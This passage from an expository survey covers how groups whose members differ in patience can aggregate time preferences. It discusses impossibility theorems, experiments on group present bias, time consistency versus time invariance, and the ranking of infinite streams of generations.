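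Jackson and Yariv prove that majority voting over streams is always intransitive when there are at least three people, all with the same utility function for each period's result, and no majority shares a discount factor. This is because the lists of weights $(1,\delta_i,\delta_i^2,\ldots)$ for people with different discount factors are linearly independent. With enough periods, one can therefore change a stream to produce any pattern of small gains and losses among them, including the one in Condorcet's profile. The published version, *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), extends the conclusion to non-dictatorial voting methods in general.

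The cycles arise only when people can choose from a wide range of streams. Pakhnin describes a procedure, proposed in 1978, in which each member names the stream she would choose for the group and people then vote only on those. The stream named by the member with the median discount factor beats all the others. It wins because nobody may propose the kind of plan that unites Ann and Bob, even though most people would prefer such a plan.

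### Consumption that people can trade

So far Ann and Bob have shared one stream. If each has a separate stream, society has more alternatives to compare, and the impossibility is easier to prove. *Can Social Preferences be both Stationary and Paretian?* (Zuber 2011) shows that a social ranking of such streams can be stationary and respect the Pareto principle only if everyone's utility is a sum over periods with the same constant discount rate and society is utilitarian. A companion paper, *The aggregation of preferences* (2011), assumes that society keeps to its plans and ignores the past. To respect the Pareto principle, such a society must add up people's utilities, and those utilities must themselves be sums over periods. Its ranking is still stationary only if everyone has the same constant discount rate.

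The conflict appears when society adds up Ann's and Bob's utilities. It is then indifferent between giving one extra unit to Ann today and giving it to Bob today. If we postpone both gifts by a day, Ann's is worth 0.5 and Bob's 0.9, so society prefers the gift to Bob. If society weights Ann and Bob differently, the same problem arises with gifts of different sizes. Following one person's preferences, as with shared streams, would not help either. A society that followed Ann alone would be indifferent to a gift for Bob that makes nobody worse off, and strong Pareto rules that out.

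But in practice, private streams are often much less of a problem, because people with different discount factors can trade. In *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, Gollier and Zeckhauser (2005) study a group that shares a fixed amount at each moment and divides it efficiently, so that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. Impatient members consume more early on and patient ones more later. Suppose Ann and Bob each receive 50 units a day forever, each one's utility is the logarithm of consumption, and they trade units on one day for units on another at prices that balance supply and demand. Ann then consumes about 83 units on day 0, then 74, 61 and 46 on the next three days, and only 1.4 on day 10. In effect, she borrows from Bob on days 0 to 2 and repays him from day 3 onwards, and both prefer this to consuming 50 units every day.

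The group as a whole still behaves as if it had a discount rate. If $d_i$ is person $i$'s rate, the group's rate is

$$d=\frac{\sum_i d_iT_i}{\sum_i T_i}, \qquad T_i=-\frac{u_i'(c_i)}{u_i''(c_i)}.$$

The number $T_i$ measures how readily $i$ accepts changes in her consumption over time. Someone who can't tolerate any change won't shift consumption between dates, so her patience has no influence on the group's rate. If people tolerate changes more easily when they consume more, as economists usually assume, patient members gain influence as their consumption grows, and the group's discount rate falls over time. With logarithmic utility, the pair's joint weight on each day is again a weighted sum of Ann's weight and Bob's. Ann's counts five times as much because she consumes five times as much on day 0.

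But they no longer need to agree on those weights. Each can borrow or save according to a personal plan, and a declining group rate only describes the result. The arrangement relies on Ann repaying Bob, and Gollier and Zeckhauser assume that people can commit themselves at the start. If the pair went back to 50 units each on day 3, when Ann's repayments were due to begin, Bob would get nothing in return for what he had lent her.

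Even with commitment, Pareto efficiency alone seems a poor guide to dividing resources over long periods. Pakhnin explains that in standard growth models, every Pareto-efficient allocation eventually leaves practically everything to the most patient person, however slight the difference in patience, while the others' consumption falls towards zero.

Pakhnin also gives an example of why trade can't always replace a collective decision. A village can divide its meadow into plots and let each household graze its cattle at its own pace, but it can't divide a fishing ground this way because the fish move around. Even if it issued tradable quotas, somebody would still have to decide how many fish the whole village may catch this year. No market sets that total, so the villagers have to together choose a single stream of catches over time. The same goes for carbon permits and the climate.

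### What groups do in experiments

The theorem follows logically from its assumptions, so experiments can't confirm or refute it. If a group is consistent, it must violate one of those assumptions, perhaps by following one member or by turning down something that everyone wants. Experiments can help us find out which assumption real groups violate, and whether they combine their members' preferences even roughly as in the utilitarian example.

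Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, asked 60 people to act as social planners. Each made 38 choices on behalf of a group of three other people, with real money at stake for the group. The researchers wanted to control everyone's patience, so they assigned discount factors and calculated what each reward was worth to each member. In one choice, the first member had a discount factor of 0.2, the second had one of 0.9, and the third got 80 cents in any case. The planner chose between two rewards and later faced the same choice with both rewards one period further away:

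| Choice | Payoffs from the sooner reward | Total | Payoffs from the later reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 105, 105, 80 | 290 | 32, 144, 80 | 256 |
| Delayed | 21, 95, 80 | 196 | 6, 130, 80 | 216 |

A planner who maximises the total picks the sooner reward in the original choice and the later one in the delayed choice, as more than a third of the subjects did. Over several such pairs, three quarters of the planners were present-biased and only one of the 60 was always consistent. Roughly a third acted as if they cared only about the total, and the others also cared somewhat about equality.

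These results are good evidence that people who decide for others add up gains and losses, but weaker evidence about time, because no one in the experiment waited for anything and the planners mostly saw only the calculated payoffs. The planners could also have been consistent in these pairs despite the theorem. Each reward arrived on a single date, and for such choices a planner can use the average discount factor without overruling a unanimous preference. The average for the first two members is 0.55, which favours the sooner reward both times, but most planners evidently didn't want to decide that way.

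In *Patience and Time Consistency in Collective Decisions*, Denant-Boèmont, Diecidue and L'Haridon (2013) brought 60 people in Rennes back for three sessions, four weeks apart. They asked them how much money at an earlier date would be as good as €100 at a later one. Groups of five answered the same question about €500 to share equally. Each group held four anonymous straw polls and then a final vote, and the median answer became the group's decision.

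The groups were much more patient than their members. Groups answered with the full later amount in 80.6 per cent of their decisions, as if a delay of a few weeks didn't matter, while individuals did so in 42.3 per cent of theirs. Individuals' answers shifted by a few per cent on some of the consistency tests, but groups showed no significant inconsistency on any of them. A simulated planner who combined the members' individual answers was inconsistent, as the individuals were.

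The details suggest that this is not a counterexample to the theorem. Most groups were consistent because they hardly discounted at all, which was also what their patient members wanted. Among people who had been patient on their own, 78 per cent got their way in most group decisions, while none of the impatient people did. The groups behaved much as if they had adopted one member's discount factor. Members also voted only on a single amount of money, and the median answer won, so a coalition like Ann and Bob's had no plan to propose. Denant-Boèmont and colleagues suspect that the straw polls created a bandwagon effect. They add that people who sign up for three sessions may be unusually good at planning, and that a payment guarantee from the French Treasury may have made everyone more patient.

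Choices about money can also mislead, because someone who can borrow or save elsewhere needn't consume a payment on the day it arrives. Chaudhry and Hussain's *Fickle groups* (2024) therefore used work. The researchers asked 425 female community health workers in Pakistan to divide household visits between two days a week apart, both alone and in random pairs. The workers made each decision a week before the first of the two days and again on that day, and the researchers put one of each worker's 30 decisions into practice.

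When the first day arrived, individuals assigned about 9 per cent fewer visits to it than they had a week earlier, and pairs assigned about 13 per cent fewer. So the pairs were less consistent than their members, the opposite of what happened in Rennes. Pairs whose members differed more in their discount factors tended to be more present-biased, as one would expect if pairs added up their members' preferences. But the present bias of the more present-biased member had the strongest influence. The theorem assumes that every member is consistent alone, and these workers weren't, so much of the pairs' inconsistency would probably have been there even if both members had been equally patient.

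## Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

Ann and Bob planned to wait for 1.25 on day 11 rather than take 1 on day 10, but when day 10 came they dropped the plan because they began measuring delays from that day. They could have kept the plan by continuing to judge everything from day 0. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, argue that a group whose members differ in patience can keep to its plans in this way. In their view, economists overlooked this possibility because they used "time consistency" to mean two other properties combined.

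### Three properties

Let $\succsim_t$ be society's ranking, on day $t$, of streams that start on that day. Let $(a,C)$ be the stream that gives $a$ on its first day and continues with $C$.

- Stationarity: delaying two streams equally doesn't change their ranking. In symbols, $(a,C)\succsim_t(a,C')$ if and only if $C\succsim_t C'$.
- Time invariance: society uses the same ranking every day. In symbols, $C\succsim_t C'$ if and only if $C\succsim_{t+1}C'$.
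- Time consistency: tomorrow's ranking confirms today's plan. In symbols, $(a,C)\succsim_t(a,C')$ if and only if $C\succsim_{t+1}C'$, once $a$ has happened.

The definitions involve three comparisons: $(a,C)$ with $(a,C')$ today, $C$ with $C'$ today, and $C$ with $C'$ tomorrow. Each property requires a different pair of these to have the same result, so any two properties imply the third. However, a society can be time-consistent without being stationary or time-invariant.

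Pakhnin gives examples in which each property holds without the others. Here they are with numbers filled in:

| The only property that holds | Weights on day 0 for days 0, 1 and 2 | Weights on day 1 for days 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Stationarity | 1, 0.9, 0.81 | 1, 0.5, 0.25 |
| Time invariance | 1, 0.45, 0.405 | 1, 0.45, 0.405 |
| Time consistency | 1, 0.45, 0.405 | 1, 0.9, 0.81 |

Consider a choice between a benefit of 1 on day 1 and a benefit of 1.25 on day 2. On day 0, all three planners prefer to wait. On day 1, the stationary planner has a new discount factor of 0.5, so the later benefit is worth only 0.63 to her and she takes the 1. The time-invariant planner also takes the 1, because she always gives extra weight to the present day. The time-consistent planner never overturns a plan, so she still waits. Her rule has changed, though, because on day 0 she would have taken 1 immediately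 over 1.25 a day later.

Jackson and Yariv's theorem implies that if a group's members have different discount factors, and the group respects unanimity and has no dictator, then its preferences aren't stationary. They therefore can't be both time-invariant and time-consistent, but they can be one or the other.

Millner and Heal point out that Jackson and Yariv's lab experiment tests stationarity rather than time consistency, because no time passed between the choices. To test time consistency, the researchers would have had to return when the later steps of a plan were due, as Chaudhry and Hussain did.

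### Judging everything from the first day

Suppose that on day $t$ society gives person $i$ a weight of $w_i(t)$ and ranks streams by

$$W_t(C)=\sum_i w_i(t)\sum_s\delta_i^{\,s}\,u_i(c_s),$$

where $s$ counts days from day $t$. The part of this sum that starts tomorrow gives $i$ a weight of $w_i(t)\delta_i$. Society will rank tomorrow's options as it does today only if its new weights are in the same proportions. If the weights always add up to 1, this means that

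$$w_i(t)=\frac{w_i(0)\,\delta_i^{\,t}}{\sum_j w_j(0)\,\delta_j^{\,t}}.$$

Time invariance instead requires the weights to stay constant, as Ann and Bob assumed. If they start with equal weights and follow the formula, Ann's weight falls to 36 per cent on day 1, 15 per cent on day 3 and 0.3 per cent on day 10. On day 10, the pair's discount factor between one day and the next is 0.899. Receiving 1.25 a day later is then worth 1.12, so they keep to the plan.

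Millner and Heal show that we can describe the same rule without the seemingly unfair step of shrinking Ann's weight as time passes. In their description, Ann's welfare on day 10 is her utility over the whole period since day 0, with each day discounted back to day 0. If society gives constant weights to welfare in this sense, it ranks all future streams exactly as the formula does. We can't tell from Ann's choices whether her welfare includes the past, because nothing she does can change the past. So her preferences alone don't determine whether society should be time-consistent or time-invariant.

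Millner and Heal defend time consistency with a story about identical twins. Ada and Bertha inherit a fortune on their sixtieth birthday, and a planner gives each of them half. Ten years later, impatient Ada has spent far more of her share than patient Bertha. A time-invariant planner would see only that the sisters have unequal amounts left, and would give some of Bertha's savings to Ada to make the amounts equal again. Most people would think this unfair to Bertha, since Ada has already benefited from the money she spent. Miyagishima (2023) also doubts that society should ignore the past, and mentions theories of equal opportunity that hold people responsible for their choices.

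The story is convincing because Ada got something in return for being poorer later, but Ann may get nothing. Suppose that the only decision she and Bob ever make about their garden is whether to take 1 on day 10 or 1.25 on day 11. On day 0, Ann hardly cares about either day, so judging from day 0 lets Bob decide, and Ann gets no earlier benefit to make up for it. The choice of starting date can also look arbitrary. Another couple with the same preferences, who bought their garden on day 10, would give each other equal weight and take the 1.

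The case for a fixed starting date is even weaker when the people making the decisions change. In Millner and Heal's other example, a country discovers enough oil to last for generations, and the citizens alive in each period, who differ in how much they care about later generations, decide how much to extract. Each generation will probably weigh its own members' opinions without asking what weights the discoverers used, so time invariance may be the better description of what happens. Millner and Heal don't claim that the country ought to decide this way. A planner who added up the lifetime utilities of everyone, whenever they are born, would be time-consistent, but the living would have to set aside their own opinions about how much later generations matter.

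### The growing weight of the patient

The most patient members of a time-consistent group eventually have nearly all the weight. How soon this happens depends on how much the members differ in patience. If two people start with equal weights and have yearly discount factors of 0.95 and 0.96, the less patient one still has 26 per cent of the weight after a century and 1.5 per cent after four centuries. This shift is so slow that it hardly matters for a married couple, but it might matter for a country's climate policy.

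When people consume separately, a person whose weight falls loses consumption as well as influence. *Temptation and self-control for the impure benevolent planner* (Hayashi, Kiguchi and Takeoka, 2023) describes a planner who divides one unit of a good between two people each day, where each person's utility is the logarithm of consumption. If she starts with equal weights and keeps to her original plan, each person's share equals their weight under the formula, so Ann would get half the good on day 0 and 0.3 per cent on day 10. If the planner starts again every day with equal weights, Ann always gets half.

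Hayashi and Lombardi (2020), in *Social discount rate*, argue against giving up time invariance with a more extreme case. A man who cares only about today takes his share on the first day and gets nothing after that. They doubt that a planner could stand by this arrangement on the second day, when the man is still there and has nothing. They also object that time consistency becomes trivial without time invariance, since society can adopt any ranking on the first day and stick to it.

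Passing a test of consistency does little to justify a plan if any plan can pass. Hayashi (2011), in *Consistent updating of social welfare functions*, agrees with Millner and Heal that a society, unlike a rational individual, shouldn't always ignore the past, but he requires more than consistency. If society's first ranking satisfies some ethical principle, its later rankings must satisfy that principle too. For example, Ann and Bob can't justify their plan on day 0 by saying that each person's future utility counts equally, because under the formula it no longer counts equally on day 1. They can say that each person's utility since day 0 counts equally, which remains true. The requirement stops them from giving one reason for a plan and another for keeping to it, but it doesn't determine when they should start counting.

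Some evidence suggests that households take the past into account. Millner and Heal cite a 2014 study of household spending by Adams and colleagues, which rejected the hypothesis that households have constant weights and a single discount factor. The study found considerable support for a model in which members differ in patience and their weights change as the formula requires.

### Planners who can't bind themselves

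A planner who could commit to a plan on day 0 wouldn't need to persuade anyone to follow it on day 10. If she can't commit, she can still anticipate her later choices and pick the best plan that she will actually follow. Pakhnin reports a result by Drugeon and Wigniolle that, when people consume separately, have the same utility function and always get equal weights, such a planner divides consumption equally among them on each date. Differences in patience then affect only the group's total consumption on each date. Ann no longer ends up with nothing, but she and Bob miss the gains from trading with each other.

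A plan may also survive because nobody can get everyone's consent to change it. Hayashi and colleagues mention a 2013 result by Heal and Millner that the original plan is renegotiation-proof. On day 10, the plan still maximises a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's utilities, with a small positive weight on Ann's. Any change that benefits Ann must therefore hurt Bob, and he can refuse. This protects the plan only if changing it requires unanimity, since in a larger group most people may be impatient and want to abandon it.

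Hayashi and colleagues study a planner who feels this pressure. She ranks menus, the sets of options that a decision leaves open for later, and may prefer a smaller menu because it removes a temptation. She respects unanimity when comparing fixed streams, is never tempted by something that everyone thinks is worse, and is tempted to side with a majority. Her considered ranking must still match that of one person, whom the paper calls a "commitment dictator". But if she can't bind herself, she compromises between that ranking and what the majority wants now. Other people's tastes therefore affect her choices, but their patience doesn't. If the temptation also depends on the future, it too must follow one person's preferences.

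### Following fewer unanimous preferences

Another way to escape the impossibility is to keep all three properties and weaken the Pareto principle. This is easiest to justify when disagreements about time and taste cancel out. Billot and Qu, in *Perfect Altruism Breeds Time Consistency*, describe a couple, Ana and Bob, who are deciding whether to have a child. Life without one has a utility of 0 for both. With equal weights, their other utilities and discount factors are as follows:

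| | Having a small child | Having a grown-up child | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.96 | −2 | 0.99 |
| Bob | −1.9 | 18 | 0.1 |

Ana expects to lose 0.02 from having a child and Bob expects to lose 0.1, so both are against it. They agree only because Ana, who expects the later effects to be bad, gives them a lot of weight, while Bob expects them to be good but gives them little. If they exchanged discount factors, Ana would expect to gain 1.76 and Bob 15.92.

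Billot and Qu therefore propose that society follow a unanimous preference only if everyone would still have it using any other person's discount factor. Hayashi and Lombardi propose essentially the same condition, which they call "consensus Pareto". They argue that upbringing and education shape people's patience, so society shouldn't hold each person fully responsible for it. One can object that a discount factor, unlike a forecast, can't turn out to be wrong. Hayashi and Lombardi reply that in Savage's theory beliefs are also only part of someone's preferences, and they concede that the final judgement is ideological.

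This condition lets society add up people's utility functions without following one person's tastes, but it doesn't let a stationary society average their discount factors. Hayashi and Lombardi prove that if people have different discount factors and sufficiently diverse tastes, society must adopt one member's discount factor. If the rule must also treat people alike and never jump when preferences change slightly, society weights their utilities equally and uses the discount factor at a fixed rank, such as the lowest, the median or the highest.

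Averaging fails because of offers like the one in the last section, which added 47 today, took away 140 tomorrow and added 100 the day after. Ann and Bob have the same tastes, so they would still want that offer after swapping discount factors, but a society with an average factor of 0.7 would reject it. To permit averaging, Billot and Qu further restrict their condition to streams that differ only in the first two periods. Together with stationarity, the restricted condition holds exactly when society's utility function and discount factor are both weighted averages of its members'. The first two periods determine the average, and stationarity extends it to all later periods.

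The resulting discount factor depends on which two periods we choose. Billot and Qu show that comparing the first period with any single later one also yields a constant discount factor. Averaging Ann's and Bob's weights for day 1 gives 0.7, while averaging their weights for day 10 gives 0.175, or a daily factor of 0.84. More seriously, society can now reject the three-day offer even though Ann and Bob both want it and their tastes don't conflict. The example of the child doesn't justify that, so anyone who accepts it must think that keeping the average discount factor constant is a good enough reason to overrule people.

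### Counting future generations

The three-day offer looks worse if different people live on each day. Those born on day 1 lose 140 at once and gain at most 90. Feng and Ke (2018), in *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, require society to follow a preference only if everyone in every present and future generation shares it. In their model each person lives for one period, cares about later periods, and has a descendant who has the same tastes and discounts in the same way. Society can then stop a selfish generation from destroying the environment, even if everyone alive wants to.

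Suppose first that Ann and her descendants are the only people, each with a discount factor of 0.5, and society wants to use 0.7. It gives Ann a weight of 1. That puts 0.5 on day 1, so society gives Ann's child a weight of 0.2 to make up the difference. On day 2, Ann's preferences contribute 0.25 and her child's contribute $0.2\times0.5=0.1$, so her grandchild needs a weight of 0.14 to bring the total to 0.49. In general, if society's discount factor is $\delta$ and Ann's is $\delta_A$, the generation born on day $s\geq1$ gets a weight of

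$$\delta^{\,s-1}(\delta-\delta_A).$$

Every generation has a positive weight if and only if $\delta$ is greater than $\delta_A$. Society is more patient than Ann because each new generation adds concern for its own time and none for the past.

Now suppose we add Bob and his descendants, with a discount factor of 0.9. If both families have the same tastes and there are finitely many periods, any social discount factor above 0.5 works, because society can give Bob's family a small weight and make up the difference with weight on Ann's descendants. If their tastes are linearly independent, roughly meaning that neither can stand in for the other, the weights within each family must produce society's discount factor on their own. For Bob's family, a factor of 0.7 would require giving his child a weight of $-0.2$ times Bob's own. So society must be more patient than its most patient member, with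 a discount factor above 0.9.

Such a society is stationary, time-invariant and time-consistent, and it ignores nobody. Feng and Ke think this supports the near-zero discount rate in the Stern review, a report on climate change for the British government. At the review's rate of 0.1 per cent a year, a benefit a century away has 90 per cent of its present weight. At the 3 per cent preferred by the economist William Nordhaus, it has 5 per cent. But the theorem requires only that society's rate be below that of its most patient member. If that person discounts at 1 per cent a year, the theorem allows 0.9 per cent as well as 0.1.

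The bound also jumps from 0.5 to 0.9 as soon as the families' tastes differ at all, which is odd because nobody could measure tastes that precisely. With an infinite horizon, the higher bound applies even when tastes are the same. Hayashi and Lombardi note that applying the principle within a life treats one person's successive selves as separate individuals. That makes sense for climate policy, but it is less attractive for Ann and Bob's garden, where tomorrow's Ann would count as a different person from today's.

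### Ranking only what every discount rate supports

Economists disagree about which discount rate to use. In *On Multiple Discount Rates*, Chambers and Echenique (2018) look for rules that don't depend on choosing a single rate. They cite Martin Weitzman's survey of more than 2,000 economists, who recommended rates for long-term projects averaging 3.96 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.94 percentage points. The recommendations of fifty of the most distinguished economists varied just as much.

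In the working-paper version, Chambers and Echenique study a rule that ranks one stream above another only if the first has at least as high a discounted value at every discount factor in some set. If the set is $\{0.5,0.9\}$, society accepts the three-day offer, as Ann and Bob do, but can't compare 1 today with 1.25 tomorrow. The rule respects unanimity. It is also stationary, because delaying both streams by a day multiplies every difference in value by a positive number. If society uses the same set every day, it has all three properties without a dictator.

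The price is incompleteness. But the rule can still rank some complicated projects, even if the set contains every discount factor from 0 to 1. One example in the paper yields 1, 4 and 2 in the first three periods, then $-7$, 6 and $-2$. We can write its discounted value as

$$(1-\delta^3)+4\delta+2\delta^2(1-\delta)^3,$$

which is never negative, so everyone who discounts steadily should accept the project. Chambers and Echenique prove that such rankings always come, exactly or as a limit, from repeatedly moving something unambiguously good to an earlier date.

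To decide on the remaining projects, a society needs a complete ranking. It could average the weights that different discount factors give to each period, as Weitzman proposed, but then it is present-biased again. *Random Discounting and Assessment of Intertemporal Projects* (2025) combines discount rates using rank-dependent utility, which allows nonlinear weighting of probabilities, instead of expected utility. The paper assumes that everyone has the same utility function to isolate the effect of this change on the social discount rate.

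Chambers and Echenique also consider judging each stream by its lowest value over the set of discount factors, with values scaled so that a constant stream is worth the same at every discount factor. This cautious rule can also lead society to abandon its plans. Suppose that the set is $\{0.2,0.8\}$. Today, the lowest value is 0.16 for a benefit of 1 tomorrow and 0.064 for a benefit of 2 the day after, so society plans to take the 1. If it applies the same rule tomorrow, the lowest value is 0.2 for taking the 1 and 0.32 for waiting, so society waits. It ends up more patient than it planned to be, unlike Ann and Bob, who gave up a patient plan.

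## Infinitely many people or generations

Any discount factor below 1 gives later generations less weight than earlier ones. The philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote in 1928 that doing so "arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". The obvious alternative is to give every generation the same weight, which would be easy if we knew which generation was the last. Because we don't, economists often treat the future as an endless series of generations, and equal treatment is then hard even to define.

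Let $x=(x_1,x_2,x_3,\ldots)$ be a stream in which $x_t$ is the well-being of generation $t$. Most of the theorems below assume that we can compare well-being between generations, so the difficulty has a different source from the one in Arrow's theorem.

### Why full impartiality fails

A fully impartial society would be indifferent between a stream and any rearrangement of it. Raising the first generation from 0 to 1 in the stream $(0,1,0,1,0,1,\ldots)$ gives $(1,1,0,1,0,1,\ldots)$. This new stream is better for the first generation and worse for nobody, so by strong Pareto it is better.

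But the new stream is also a rearrangement of the old one. Generation 1 gets the level that generation 2 had, each even-numbered generation gets the level of the next even-numbered one, and each odd-numbered generation after the first gets the level of the previous odd-numbered one. This uses every old level exactly once, so full impartiality makes the two streams equally good. This conflict can't arise in a finite population, because raising someone from 0 to 1 changes the number of ones.

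Applying the Pareto principle only when everybody gains doesn't help. Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, gives an example due to Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel. Arrange the generations in a line that is endless in both directions, and give them these levels:

| Generation | … | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old level | … | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | … |
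| New level | … | 1/3 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.83 | … |

Levels fall towards 0 on the left and rise towards 2 on the right. Each generation gets the level its neighbour on the right had before, so everyone is better off even though the set of levels is unchanged.

Most theorists therefore require only finite anonymity, which says that society must be indifferent when finitely many generations exchange levels. It does not cover either of the rearrangements above, because both move infinitely many generations.

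### Orderings that nobody can describe

In 1965 Peter Diamond proved that no complete and transitive ranking of streams satisfies all three of finite anonymity, strong Pareto and continuity, a result he credited to Menahem Yaari. Continuity means roughly that tiny changes in everyone's level can't make the ranking jump. Lauwers considers this condition controversial because it depends on how we measure the distance between streams, and under one such measure every ranking is continuous.

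Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra dropped continuity in 2003 and asked only for a function that gives better streams higher numbers. They proved that with finite anonymity and strong Pareto there is no such function. We can prove this using only the levels 0 and 1:

1. List all the fractions between 0 and 1 as $r_1,r_2,r_3,\ldots$. For each real number $z$ between 0 and 1, let $x(z)$ be the stream in which generation $t$ gets 1 if $r_t<z$ and 0 otherwise. Let $x^+(z)$ be the same stream with one generation raised from 0 to 1.
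2. By strong Pareto, $x^+(z)$ has a higher number than $x(z)$. So each $z$ has an interval of its own between the two numbers.
3. If $z'$ is greater than $z$, then $x(z')$ gives 1 to everyone who gets it in $x(z)$ and to infinitely many others. After at most one exchange of levels, it is therefore also better than $x^+(z)$ by strong Pareto. So the intervals for $z$ and $z'$ don't overlap.
4. Every interval contains a fraction. But there are more real numbers than fractions, so there can't be a separate interval for each $z$.

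Diamond's theorem follows, because a continuous ranking that satisfies strong Pareto always has a numerical representation.

Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that a complete ranking can satisfy both principles if we don't require it to be continuous or representable by numbers. He started with the comparisons the principles require, which rank one stream above another when some finite rearrangement of the first is better for somebody and worse for nobody than the second. These leave most pairs unranked. He then used a general lemma that any such partial ranking extends to a complete one. The lemma relies on the axiom of choice, which allows us to pick one member from each of infinitely many sets without giving a rule for picking. So the proof doesn't specify how the complete ranking orders the remaining pairs.

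*Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (Zame 2007) showed that a more informative proof is impossible. Suppose that levels can be any number from 0 to 1, and that a complete ranking satisfies finite anonymity and ranks one stream above another whenever every generation has a higher level in it. From such a ranking, Zame constructs a set of numbers to which we can't consistently assign a length. The axioms that suffice for almost all of economics and classical analysis don't imply that such sets exist, so they don't imply that the ranking exists either. Even with the full axiom of choice, nobody can define a particular ranking and prove that it has the required properties.

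Zame also claimed that any such ranking is indifferent between almost all pairs of streams. Greinecker and Nielsen's correction, which has the same title as Zame's paper, *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, gives a counterexample, a ranking that is strict between almost all pairs. The mistake doesn't affect Zame's other theorems.

Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, reached a similar conclusion for streams of zeros and ones, using a Pareto condition that applies when infinitely many generations gain. Any infinite list of dates defines two streams. The first gives 1 to the generations from the first date up to the second, from the third up to the fourth, and so on. The second gives 1 to the generations in the remaining gaps. A complete ranking determines whether the first stream is worse than the second, and Lauwers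 shows that we can always change whether it is worse by deleting some dates from the list. If the first stream is worse, deleting the first date is enough, because the first stream then becomes the old second stream, and the second becomes the old first stream without its first block of ones. The lists for which the first stream is worse therefore form a "non-Ramsey set", another object whose existence we can't prove without a strong choice axiom.

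Lauwers borrows an image from the mathematician Hermann Weyl to describe a ranking that exists but that nobody can write down. It is like a treasure that we know exists but whose location nobody will ever disclose. A planner can't use such a ranking to choose between two climate policies.

The impossibility depends on which levels of well-being are possible. If they are the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, society can rank streams by their worst-off generation. This rule is complete, satisfies finite anonymity and counts any change that benefits everyone as an improvement, though it does not register most improvements that benefit only some generations. *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (2026) finds that for one slightly more demanding Pareto condition, and for any set of possible levels, either a numerical rule exists or nobody can describe a complete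 ranking.

### Ranking only some streams

Society can keep finite anonymity and strong Pareto if it leaves some pairs of streams unranked. Economists in the 1960s proposed the overtaking criterion, which compares running totals. In one version, a stream is at least as good as another if its running total is never lower from some date on. For example, $(2,0,1,0,1,0,\ldots)$ has running totals of 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, while $(0,1,0,1,0,1,\ldots)$ has 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3. The first stream is always ahead, so it is better. Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2007), in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams*, prove that no numerical function preserves this ranking.

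This version also ranks $(1,0,1,0,\ldots)$ above $(0,1,0,1,\ldots)$, because the first stream is ahead at every odd date and level at every even one. That looks like impatience, since the streams differ only in which generation of each pair comes out ahead. We could require indifference between them by allowing exchanges within every pair, but strong Pareto then rules out stationarity. By exchanges within pairs, the following streams are equally good:

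- $a=(1,0,1,0,1,0,\ldots)$
- $b=(0,1,1,0,1,0,\ldots)$
- $c=(0,1,0,1,0,1,\ldots)$

Both $b$ and $c$ begin with 0, so stationarity implies that the streams left after removing it, $(1,1,0,1,0,\ldots)$ and $(1,0,1,0,1,\ldots)$, are equally good. The second of these is $a$, which is as good as $c$. So $(1,1,0,1,0,\ldots)$ is as good as $c$, although it is better for the first generation and the same for all the others.

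Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, object more generally to relying on the order of generations, because infinitely many people might live at the same time, and they would have no natural order. Goodman and Lederman propose permutation invariance, which requires that the ranking of two distributions stay the same if we rearrange both in the same way.

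Together with strong Pareto, this rules out completeness. Exchanging odd and even positions turns $a$ into $c$ and $c$ into $a$, so neither can be better, and a complete ranking must make them equally good. If the first person in $a$ is lowered from 1 to 0, the result still has infinitely many ones, none of them where $c$ has a one. Another rearrangement therefore exchanges it with $c$, and these two must also be equally good. The result is then as good as $a$, which violates strong Pareto.

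For whole-number levels, Goodman and Lederman favour a simple rule on which one distribution is at least as good as another if only finitely many people are worse off under it and other people's gains at least make up for the losses. Suppose that in one stream 99 of every hundred generations get 1 and the other gets 0, and that a second stream swaps the 1s and 0s. Most people would prefer the first, but the rule can't compare them. If people have no natural order, though, "99 of every hundred" means nothing, since listing them differently would change the proportion. Goodman and Lederman prove that no ranking that satisfies their axioms, some of which are about lotteries, compares more pairs than this rule does.

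### Discounting and the far future

Under both the overtaking criterion and Goodman and Lederman's rule, any finite sacrifice by the present generation is worth making if every later generation gains a unit. Kenneth Arrow thought it wrong to demand such extreme saving of anyone, and saw this as a reason to discount. Tjalling Koopmans preferred equal treatment in principle, but his axioms for discounted utility, which include continuity and stationarity, imply a discount factor below 1. In his Nobel lecture he described the loss to distant generations as "Perhaps a pity, but not a sin."

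An example from Lauwers makes the loss look more serious. Suppose that $n$ generations spare a forest and get 0.1 each, the next $n$ cut it down and get 1 each, and everyone after that gets 0. If all generations cut sustainably, each gets 0.25. With a discount factor of $\delta$, and weights scaled to add up to 1, destroying the forest is worth

$$0.1+0.9\,\delta^n-\delta^{2n}.$$

This reaches about 0.30 when $\delta^n$ is 0.45, so society destroys the forest. With $\delta=0.99$, the best plan has $n=79$, and a discount factor closer to 1 delays the destruction but doesn't prevent it.

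Stéphane Zuber and Geir Asheim suggested discounting by rank instead of date, with the largest weight on the worst-off generation. In its general form, their rule depends only on generations at or below the lowest level that the stream keeps approaching in the long run. It favors preserving the forest, because that level is 0 if society destroys the forest and 0.25 otherwise. The rule is fully impartial, so it has to violate the Pareto principle in some cases. For example, it gives $(1,\tfrac12,\tfrac13,\ldots)$ the same value as a stream of zeros, although every generation is better off in the first.

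Graciela Chichilnisky looked for a compromise between the present and the far future. A rule makes the present a dictator, in her sense, if what happens after some date can never reverse a strict preference, however good or bad it is. Discounting does this. A rule makes the future a dictator if what happens before some date can never matter in this way. With continuity and an independence condition, she showed that a complete ranking that avoids both must follow a formula of the form

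$$C(x)=\sum_t\lambda_t x_t+\varphi(x).$$

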